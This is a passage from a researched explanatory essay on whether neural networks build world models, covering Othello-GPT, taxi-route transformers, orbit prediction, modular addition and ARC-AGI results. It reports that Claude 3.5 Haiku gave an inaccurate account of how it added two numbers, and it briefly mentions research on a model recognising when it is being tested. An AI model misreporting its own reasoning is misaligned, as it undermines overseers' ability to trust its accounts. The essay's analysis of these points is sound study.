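makes that square "mine", where α sets the strength of the change. After such edits the network made 0.10 errors per position on average, compared with 2.72 without them.

The network seems to use other methods besides its board representation to predict legal moves. In the second half of a game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough at that stage, when few squares are empty and more of them are legal moves. Editing the board representation still changed the predictions in these positions, so the network seems to use it there too.

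In 2024 other researchers studied how Othello-GPT works out the board and found many small rules tied to particular squares. One unit becomes active when a player has just moved on A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied. It pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct it. A person who had learned how discs flip would apply the same rule anywhere on the board, but this unit works only in that one place. The researchers also found units that detect most of the 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal. Their best guess was that the network uses a collection of independent heuristics, though they couldn't rule out that it also has a more compact method.

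Othello-GPT therefore seems to have a world model that it builds with a bag of heuristics. It represents the board and uses that representation to predict moves, but it works out the board from many local rules. Its design may largely force it to work this way, because a game can last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers. Nanda and colleagues point out that it can't update the board one move at a time, as a person can, so it has to do much of the work in parallel.

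Other networks trained on Othello also represent the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA and Qwen, and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions between places in Manhattan, using the start and end points of real taxi rides. Each training sequence consisted of a start, a destination and a list of moves such as "north" or "east". One network learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that would be shortest if street lengths were slightly different, and a third from random routes. Nearly 100% of their predicted turns were legal. For new pairs of places, the first network found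 the shortest route 97% of the time.

Legal moves can be poor evidence that a network keeps track of its situation. Suppose players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs. A program that chooses columns at random, with no record of the game, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer continuations. In their street map, what a driver can legally do next depends only on the current intersection and the destination, which together make up the state. Their tests ask two questions:

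- If two routes lead to the same state, does the network accept the same continuations after both?
- If two routes lead to different states, does the network accept the continuations that are legal from one and reject them from the other?

They counted a continuation as accepted if the network gave each turn in it a probability above 1%.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Linear probe finds the intersection | Same state treated alike | Different states told apart |
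|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

A probe alone isn't enough to show what a network represents. The probe could read the current intersection from the first network's activations 91% of the time, but the network treated two routes to the same state alike only 10% of the time.

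Some of the low scores in the last column result from the training. A network trained only on shortest routes will give a low probability to legal turns that lead away from the destination, which lowers its score. This doesn't explain the errors of the network trained on random routes, which still failed to treat the same state alike half the time.

The researchers also drew the map that this third network's routes implied. They kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a route couldn't be drawn without one. The map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. When they drew another map from correct routes, with random errors added at the network's error rate, it was much closer to the real one. So the network's errors were not just random slips by a system with a good map.

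They added detours to test whether this matters in practice. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's turn with the legal turn it had ranked lowest. A legal route to the destination always remained.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid routes, trained on shortest routes | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Valid routes, trained on random routes | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

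The shortest routes in the training data had about 38 turns on average. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about 32% of such routes would include a detour. The first network's success rate fell by a similar amount, 33 points, so a single detour was probably enough to make it fail on almost any route. A human driver who missed a turn would usually find another way.

The network trained on random routes handled detours much better, despite its impossible streets, because its training had included many odd combinations of place and destination like those a detour produces. Similarly, an Othello network trained on random games usually treated identical boards alike and handled unexpected moves, while one trained on championship games did neither. Expert games and efficient routes are good examples to imitate, but they cover fewer situations than random ones.

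Bhatia's sliding-tile network also fails the first of these tests, because it treats a solved board at the start differently from a solved board at the end. GPT-4 fails it too. It solved every seating puzzle with three people and a full set of clues, but when two different sets of clues left the same seating plans possible, it treated them alike only 21% of the time.

### Planets and the law of gravity

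In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet, and his laws also apply to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's laws.

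They trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation in a quantity that a prediction accounts for, so 1 is perfect.) They then trained it further to output the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. A network that already represented masses and distances should need only a few examples to learn this formula. But when the researchers gave the network 1% of the correct forces for our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly.

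In a larger test, the researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. It found a different formula for the network's forces in each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The program found Newton's law every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

The odd formulas are good evidence that the forces the network predicted followed no single law. They are weaker evidence that it had learned five bizarre laws, because a program that has to fit a formula to poor predictions will often produce a strange one. The network also may not have needed forces to predict the planets' positions. The simulated planets didn't affect one another, so Kepler's ellipses were enough.

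Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found a simpler obstacle in how the network received its data. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 separate tokens, and nothing in the input indicated which tokens stood for neighbouring places. Even after training, a linear probe could recover positions from the network's representations of these tokens only roughly (R² of 0.86). A network can't calculate distances or forces without accurate positions.

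Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on simpler orbits, with coordinates given as ordinary numbers. They added random noise to the past positions during training so that the networks learned to handle their own small errors. The researchers then varied how many past positions a network could use.

| Past positions available | R² of probes for the force | R² of probes for the shape of the ellipse |
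|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |

Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at the same speed, and the last adds the effect of gravity. A network that has only two positions therefore needs something like the force to predict the next one. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. The networks with more positions also made better predictions, so fitting an ellipse was the better solution to their task.

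This evidence comes from probes, so it doesn't establish that the networks use these quantities. But small changes to the data and the network greatly changed what a probe could find, so the original failure looks less like a general limit of transformers.

Networks trained to predict tend to form whatever representation is good enough for predicting. Vafa and colleagues found this in Othello as well, when they trained networks further to output the whole board. The boards often contained errors but frequently allowed the same legal moves as the correct boards. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' results, since an error rate of 1.7% per square averages about one wrong square per board. If that square doesn't affect which moves are legal, training on legal moves does little to correct the error.

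### Two ways of adding

Researchers have worked out the whole method a network uses for one kind of sum, modular addition. It works like a clock, on which five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition and found that the networks convert it into rotation around a circle. The method for a clock with 113 hours is as follows.

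1. Turn each number into an angle. The number *a* becomes *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number.
2. Add the angles using rules from school trigonometry, such as cos(*wa* + *wb*) = cos(*wa*) × cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) × sin(*wb*).
3. Give each possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). This equals 1 only for the right answer, because a full turn of the circle makes no difference.

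With *k* = 1, the answers next to the right one would score 0.998, almost as high as the right answer. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Nanda and colleagues found that these networks use between three and eight frequencies, or values of *k*. A wrong answer that scores well at one frequency tends to score badly at another, so the right answer has a clearly higher total. Nanda and colleagues confirmed that the network uses this method by removing particular frequencies from its activity and measuring the effect.

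The network first memorised the sums in its training data, then gradually developed the rotation method alongside the memorised answers, and finally lost the memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the sudden improvement on new sums, known as grokking, came in the last phase, although the parts responsible for it had formed earlier. Someone who measured only accuracy on new sums would have missed those parts forming.

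Even on this task, different training settings can produce different methods. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies how training produces the rotation method from random weights, which researchers were still working out.

A large language model learns to add by training on general text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million "features", units that often respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 9. They used the copy to trace which features led to the answer, and checked such explanations by suppressing or replacing features in the real model.

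The model used two parallel paths to add 36 and 59. One estimated the size of the total by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gave about 92. The other looked up the last digit in a memorised table, in which 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

This method gives exact answers as long as the estimate is less than 5 away from the true total. If the estimate were 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, which is ten too low. (A person who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85 too.)

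The last-digit path is a rule of thumb, but it applies widely. The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. The journal was founded in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, which gives 1995 for volume 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model gave the year as 1998. The same table entry therefore works in both sums and references, unlike the Othello unit that works only near A4.

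A world model differs from a bag of heuristics partly in how many cases each rule covers. The rotation method covers every sum with one rule. Claude's two paths need many rules, but together they can still add correctly. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) also concluded that language models do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Their trace of the answer showed the same two paths, with no sign of the school method. They suggest the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process. The steps a model writes out before its answer can affect that answer, but an explanation it gives afterwards is poor evidence of the method it used.

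### How much of a large model researchers can explain

Researchers can establish that a small network represents an Othello board because they know exactly what to look for. No equivalent of the board covers everything a chatbot talks about, so researchers can trace how a leading model of 2026 produces particular answers but cannot say whether it has a world model in general.

Some traces of a model's computation are convincing evidence that it reasons in steps. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before it answered "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced them with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The trace also contained a more direct path to "Austin", so the model combined reasoning with association.

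But the method gave Anthropic's researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. Their copy of the model didn't match the original exactly, and it didn't explain how the model decides which earlier words to draw on. Claude 3.5 Haiku was a small model from 2024, and models and tools have changed since, so the share of prompts for which the method gives satisfying insight could now be higher or lower.

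Neel Nanda, who worked on both the Othello and the modular addition research, has since changed how his team does interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he explains that the team now works on tasks that researchers can test on current models and that bear on important safety problems. One influence on this change was Anthropic's research on Claude Sonnet 4.5's ability to recognise that it is being tested, known as evaluation awareness.

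## The ARC puzzles as a test of learning something new

KataGo and Othello-GPT learned from enormous numbers of games. With that much practice, a system can become very good at a task without being good at learning. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring learning itself. According to the summary by Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) in *PotARCin*, he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires a new skill from limited experience of the task. Suppose one chess player reaches a certain standard after 100 games and another after 100 million. They would do equally well in a tournament, but by Chollet's definition the first is far more intelligent, if both started with the same relevant knowledge.

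Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), gives the solver very little to learn from. Each puzzle has its own rule, shown through a few pairs of coloured grids, one before a change and one after. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet published 800 of the original 1,000 puzzles and kept the rest for private tests, so that a program could not have memorised their answers. The rules rely on knowledge he considered close to innate in people, such as objects, counting and simple geometry.

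Keeping some puzzles secret stops developers from training on those puzzles, but they can still train on the public ones or on thousands of imitations. OpenAI, for example, trained its o3 model on the public ARC training set. A high score can therefore come partly from practice at this kind of puzzle, which is what Chollet wanted to exclude.

### A grid puzzle and a game

In one of the original puzzles, each demonstration is a grid of three rows and three columns, with one grey cell in every row. In the answer, each row has a single colour, which depends on where the grey cell was. Suppose the demonstrations show that left means red, middle means yellow and right means green. The solver then gets a new grid:

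| Row | Grey cell in the new grid | Row in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Middle | All yellow |
| Middle | Left | All red |
| Bottom | Right | All green |

The answer counts only if every cell is right, but the demonstrations never fully determine the rule. Beger and colleagues describe a program that generates extra examples of this puzzle on wider grids. In these examples, the colour depends on which third of the row contains the odd cell. That rule also fits every demonstration, but few people would think of it. A solver therefore has to prefer the rules that people find simple.

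The third version of the test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of 135 small turn-based games. A player learns which actions are available but gets no instructions or description of the goal. One of the public games, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player has to find out what the guards do, how the patrols move and what completes a level, and then plan a route. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reports that nine of the 13 people who tried tu93 finished all nine levels.

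### The scores from 2020 to December 2026

The first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, was hard for language models for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024). In December 2024 o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. People had averaged 64% on a somewhat easier set of the puzzles.

ARC-AGI-2 kept the format but made the puzzles harder for AI. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%, as ARC Prize reported that December. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 scored 92.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

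ARC-AGI-3 came out on 25 March 2026, and the leading models at first scored below 1%. The table gives later scores for two kinds of harness, the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can do during a test. The scores with the provider's harness come from ARC Prize. The standard-harness scores for the last three models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
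|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

On 4 December the foundation announced the results of its 2026 competition, in which programs had to run offline. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%. The best entry on ARC-AGI-3, from Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%, and the main prize for that test remains unclaimed.

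A network with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. That isn't strictly comparable with the 24% that won the 2025 competition, which used a different, private set of puzzles. The result still suggests that a small specialised program can solve a fair share of these puzzles without anything like general intelligence.

### What the harnesses keep

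In July, the 7.8% score puzzled OpenAI, because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the score "scandalous". OpenAI then looked at how the test handled the model's memory and published its findings in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

OpenAI's models write private reasoning before each reply. The official harness deleted this reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the reasoning behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. The model had to work out much of the game again on every turn.

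OpenAI changed two settings. One kept Sol's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarized a long record instead of cutting off its beginning. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much. OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT, and Chollet accepted them. According to The Decoder, he considers general-purpose settings fair if they "were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and if the settings and cost are reported with the results. He conceded that using different settings for different companies could make their scores harder to compare.

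Part of the early gap between AI and people therefore came from the test, but how much depends on which score is used as the human standard. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would have scored 48%. The two settings closed 25 of the 35 points between Sol and that average, or about 72% of the gap. They closed only 29% of the gap between Sol and a perfect score.

The models also improved. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 55 points more than Sol had in July. The provider's harness, which keeps private reasoning and uses compaction, added another 37. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that widely shared comparisons of 99.9% with 7.8%, including The Next Web's own, had combined the gains from the newer model and the different harness.

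ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for different amounts of reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard harness, Astra did worse at low effort than with no reasoning, possibly because a model with its private reasoning switched off puts more of its thinking into the visible notes, which the harness keeps. The first row suggests that retained reasoning doesn't fully explain the provider's advantage. The provider's harness still added more than 60 points with reasoning off, when there should be little reasoning to keep, probably because of how it handles long records.

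ARC Prize now reports both scores. The standard harness gives every company's model the same interface and lets the model decide what to write down. The foundation believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should succeed under those conditions. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person does. The provider's harness measures how well a model performs with the memory its developer designed for it.

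The choice of harness can change the ranking, since Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with the standard harness and behind it with the providers' own. The providers' harnesses seem better for testing whether a model can learn a new game. People remember what they were thinking a move ago, so a harness that deletes a model's reasoning gives it a handicap that no human tester had.

### The human baseline

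ARC-AGI-3 scores efficiency as well as success. For each level, the foundation compares the number of actions a player took with a human baseline. This fits Chollet's definition, because each action gives the player experience with the game, and a player who learns faster needs fewer actions.

The baseline was originally the second-best person on each level. In April 2026 ARC Prize changed it to the median person, because in at least one level a lucky early choice could decide who had the fewest actions. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that very efficient play on some levels could make up for poor play on another. An AI can therefore score 100% overall without matching the baseline on every level, although the foundation says that a score of 100% means it matched or beat the baseline on all of them. The changes raised scores by only about half a point for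 both people and AI, so they probably explain little of the later rise.

The claim that people can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two people finished each game, usually out of about ten. The foundation published 342 human attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145 (42%) succeeded. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of 12 finished sp80. The players were members of the general public who had no training and a single attempt at each game, so a failed attempt doesn't mean that the person could never have learned the game.

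The median also leaves out everyone who failed to complete a level. For the last level of sp80, it comes from just two people. This makes the baseline stricter than "median person" suggests, especially on hard levels, which only the better players finish.

With the provider's harness and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The stricter baseline makes that result more impressive, but the measure counts actions and not thinking. Human testers had 90 minutes for about nine games and earned $5 for each game they solved, so they had good reason to try things quickly instead of planning every move. Given more time and a reward for using few actions, they might have come closer to Astra.

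Chollet's definition also takes into account what a player knew before starting. ARC Prize kept the scored games hidden, so the number of actions is a good measure of experience with each game, but it doesn't measure how much a model practiced similar games during training. A person who had played thousands of puzzle games would also need fewer actions than a beginner.

### The notes GPT-6 Astra wrote

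ARC Prize also studied the notes Astra made during the games. In the game s5i5, the player uses controls to lengthen, shorten and rotate coloured mechanisms. Only four of 11 people finished it. Astra invented a shorthand in which numbers stood for colours. One note, "L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…", recorded the level, a rotation and the lengths of the mechanisms. Another, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", was a plan for the next moves. Astra also listed the coordinates of the control for each operation.

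These notes look like a world model that Astra used to plan. Researchers had to use probes to search for Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board, but Astra wrote down its model of the game. With the standard harness, Astra loses its private reasoning after each move, so it must rely heavily on its notes to continue a plan. A researcher could test how much it relies on them by changing one length in the notes and checking whether the next moves change to match. The test would not show how the network produces the notes.

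In another harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could also write and run programs. For the maze game tu93, it wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and moving patrols. It wrote another to compare its predictions with what happened in the game, as a scientist would when testing a model of an unfamiliar system. ARC Prize treats the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had neither a computer to write programs on nor a scratch pad.

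Some of the competition programs work in a similar way. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that tries short sequences of moves and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable programs. The system scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. It doesn't train its network's weights on the test games, so everything it learns about a game is in its text and files, and deleting them would remove the skill. A person who finishes a game usually remembers how to play it the next day, so these systems acquire a skill in a more limited sense than people do.

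### Right answers from unintended rules

A correct grid doesn't show which rule the solver used. Mitchell, who argued in 2018 that strange errors reveal missing understanding, has studied this problem with colleagues. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), by Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, presents 480 grid puzzles that people should find easy, with 30 for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports that people got 91% right, the program that had won an earlier ARC competition got 52%, and GPT-4 got 25%.

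In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave the same puzzles to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The models had to produce the grid and state the rule in words. The researchers classified each rule as intended, unintended (it fits the demonstrations but misses the concept) or wrong, and compared the results with rules that people had written for the 2023 research.

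In one puzzle, the intended rule is to output the colour in the middle of the input. AI systems usually receive ARC grids as text, with a number for each colour. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that appear least often, sort them, and return the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. For the row 2, 4, 7, both rules give 4. For the row 4, 9, 2, the intended rule gives 9 but Claude's still gives 4. Claude's rule is a shortcut that fitted the demonstrations and happened to give the right answer on the test grid, so it would count as a success under ordinary ARC scoring.

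The table shows the results when the models could use the programming language Python. The first two columns are for puzzles given to the models as text. People saw only images.

| | Right grids, text | Right answers based on an unintended or wrong rule | Right grids, images | Intended rules, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
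| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| People | – | about 7% | 73.0% | – |

On text, o3 scored slightly above people's 73%, which counts only their first attempt, but more of its right answers came from rules that missed the concept. On images, the models found the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. For instance, they often failed to carry out a rule they had stated correctly because they misjudged the size of a grid. The usual score therefore overestimated the models' grasp of the concepts on text and underestimated it on images.

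The comparison with people has two weaknesses. For about 19% of people's right answers, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those rules had been unintended or wrong, the human figure would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap could well be smaller than 20 points. People also saw colours instead of numbers, so a rule about the second smallest number could hardly have occurred to them. Nobody has tested whether people would use such rules if they received the puzzles as text. Beger and colleagues reply that they are challenging the common assumption that a high score on the text version shows humanlike abstraction. The result is good evidence against that assumption, whether or not people would use such rules too.

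A model may not have used the rule it stated. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, gave a wrong account of how it had added two numbers. On the ARC puzzles, the model's grid matched its stated rule in more than 90% of the cases the researchers checked, whether or not the grid was right. The stated rules are therefore reasonable evidence of how the models solved the puzzles, though weaker evidence than intervening on the network would provide.

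### Five uses of one rule

PotARCin, which Mitchell's group published in 2026, tests whether a model that solves a puzzle can use the rule in other ways. For each of 400 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, a model had to do five things:

1. write a program that carries out the rule;
2. judge whether each of five pairs of grids follows it;
3. make a new pair that follows it;
4. repair a pair that breaks it;
5. find an input that would give a certain output.

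GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and two other models produced the right grid for 63 to 89% of the puzzles, but passed all five tests for only 21 to 58%. Gemini and Claude produced the right grid at similar rates, but Gemini's rate of passing all five tests was 20.6 percentage points higher. On 50 new puzzles that the researchers made by hand, no model passed all five tests for more than 8% of the puzzles.

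Part of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model that passes each test 80% of the time would pass all five only 33% of the time if its failures were unrelated. The models did better than this calculation predicts from their separate test scores, because their failures clustered on the harder puzzles. The low figures therefore don't mean a model understood only 1 to 8% of the new rules.

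Beger and colleagues tried to separate a narrow grasp of the rule from ordinary inconsistency, using 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tests. Five different tests exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, while repeating a single test five times did so in 20.2%. So most of the failures would also have appeared if the researchers had repeated the same test. Without the test of making a new pair, the rates were nearly equal, at 15.0% and 14.4%. This is only weak evidence that models grasp a rule for one use but not another.

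The models also often gave wrong answers on one test after writing a correct program for the same rule on another. Beger and colleagues see this as self-contradiction, but each test began in a new conversation, so the model had to work out the rule again. The result could equally mean that the model finds the right rule on some tries and not on others, as happened with the easy questions that models answered repeatedly.

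PotARCin did not measure how often people pass all five tests, a comparison that would help here. Two or three team members tried each new puzzle, and the researchers kept it if at least one produced the right grid. People would probably judge pairs of grids well once they had the rule, but many might find it hard to write a correct program. The models mostly ran at low reasoning effort, to limit the cost.

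The models do seem to have a weakness that ordinary scores miss. On the new puzzles, they accepted 47 to 71% of the wrong answers that people had made or designed, a far higher rate than for most other kinds of wrong answer. These mistakes often follow a rule close to the right one, so rejecting them requires a precise grasp of the intended rule.

### What the high scores support

ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". Unlike much of the real world, the games have fixed rules, definite goals and no randomness. Faisal says the foundation is developing a fourth version for early 2027, which will test whether AI can create new ideas instead of applying known ones.

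Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, gave a similar verdict in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He has argued for years that AI needs symbolic world models, which represent objects and rules explicitly, and he sees Astra's notes as vindication. He calls the robustness of this ability "THE key question" and expects the model to have trouble with open-ended real-world tasks, where answers are hard to check. He also complains that OpenAI has published little about how the system works.

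The notes support Marcus's view that explicit symbols are useful for planning in an unfamiliar game. They are weaker support for the idea that developers must build symbols into a system, because a language model can write symbolic notes the same way it writes any other text. People outside OpenAI don't know what the company added, if anything, so they can't tell whether the result depended on built-in symbols.

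Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 is strong evidence against the claim that these systems can only repeat solutions from their training. Astra worked out the rules of hidden games and usually needed fewer actions than people who also succeeded. This also weakens Mitchell's 2018 argument, because Astra showed some of the abilities she said the programs lacked, at least within small games. It doesn't show that the models form the same concepts as people. The research on unintended rules suggests that they often don't, but it tested models from 2025 and early 2026 on still grids, and newer models may do better.

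Researchers could use the games themselves to answer Marcus's question about robustness. After a model finished tu93, they could change how one patrol moves, count how many actions the model needed to adjust, and compare that with the number needed by people who had finished the same levels. A model with a good grasp of the maze should have to relearn only the patrol.

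## What it would mean for a network to understand

GPT-6 Astra can work out the rules of a hidden game, but whether it understands the game depends on what counts as understanding. On some accounts, a system that can use something correctly in enough situations understands it. Other accounts also require a suitable internal model. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that, on these accounts, a system with poor internal representations may lack understanding however well it performs.

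Researchers disagree about which systems could understand. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes a survey of 480 language-processing researchers. When asked whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense", about 51% said yes and 49% said no. Most of the debate is between four positions: that text alone can't give a system meaning, that predicting text well requires a model of the world, that AI has an unfamiliar kind of understanding, and that people who ask the question are mistaking a tool for a mind.

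### Text without the world

The best-known case against learning meaning from text comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. They distinguish form, the marks and sounds of language, from meaning, which they define as a relation:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions, I is the set of things people intend to communicate, and M contains every pair (e, i) in which e can convey i. Understanding e means working out i. Intents are about something outside language, such as a window the speaker wants open. Text contains only the expressions, so Bender and Koller conclude that a model trained only to predict text can't learn the pairs, however much text it gets. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, Stevan Harnad made a similar point in 1990 when he argued that nobody could learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary alone. The missing connection between words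 and things is called grounding.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of the speakers. It can manage small talk, but when the other speaker sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can only reply with vague praise, because it has never seen a coconut or a rope. When a bear attacks her and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus can't help. GPT-2, an early language model, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the bear question.

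Today's chatbots give usable advice about bears, so that part of the illustration no longer holds. But the argument was about systems trained only on text. Bender and Koller say it doesn't apply to systems that also learn from pictures, and they accept that a suitably equipped system could learn some meaning from computer code that comes with tests of what the code does. Many leading models now learn from images too, so the argument doesn't show that they haven't learned meaning, nor does their success refute it.

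Other critics reject the definition of meaning. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarises Piantadosi and Hill as holding that meaning comes from how a system's internal states relate to one another. On this view, a model could learn a lot about "coconut" from its relations to "palm", "husk" and "milk". Othello-GPT is a small example. It learned to represent a board from lists of moves alone, though it could not have learned from them that the discs are round.

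*On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) clarifies the disagreement using Gottlob Frege's distinction between reference and sense. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but they differ in sense because they present it differently. A model trained on text might have much of the sense of a word without its reference. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that researchers can map the numbers a text model uses for words onto those a vision model uses for pictures, accurately enough to find the right visual concept. This suggests that text preserves much of the structure of the visible world. But if the mapping requires labelled examples, those examples supply the connection that Bender and Koller say is missing.

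*A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) also supports a weaker version of their claim. It proves that systems trained on text without its context learn impoverished representations of what speakers intend. "It's cold in here" may be a request to shut the window or a complaint about the landlord, and the words alone aren't enough to tell which. Even an impoverished representation captures some meaning, though, so the proof supports only the weaker claim.

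In their 2022 essay *AI and the limits of language*, Browning and LeCun are also less skeptical than Bender and Koller. They grant language models "some genuine understanding" but call it shallow, like that of students who repeat their professors' jargon. Their main reason is that language conveys limited information. It can't easily describe an irregular shape or the movements needed to surf a wave, and people understand sentences quickly because they already know the world the sentences are about. They conclude that a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence.

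Melanie Mitchell adds, in her Yale Review essay, that people actively seek information, intervene in the world and care about the consequences, whereas a language model learns by passively predicting the next token. Consistent with this, Bender and Koller cite research in which babies learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds when the speaker was in the room but not when the speaker was on television. Such studies don't show that every learner must learn language the way people do. Models that play unfamiliar games also choose actions and learn from the results, so the contrast is weaker than it was, although the models still have no body and nothing at stake.

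### Prediction as a reason to model the world

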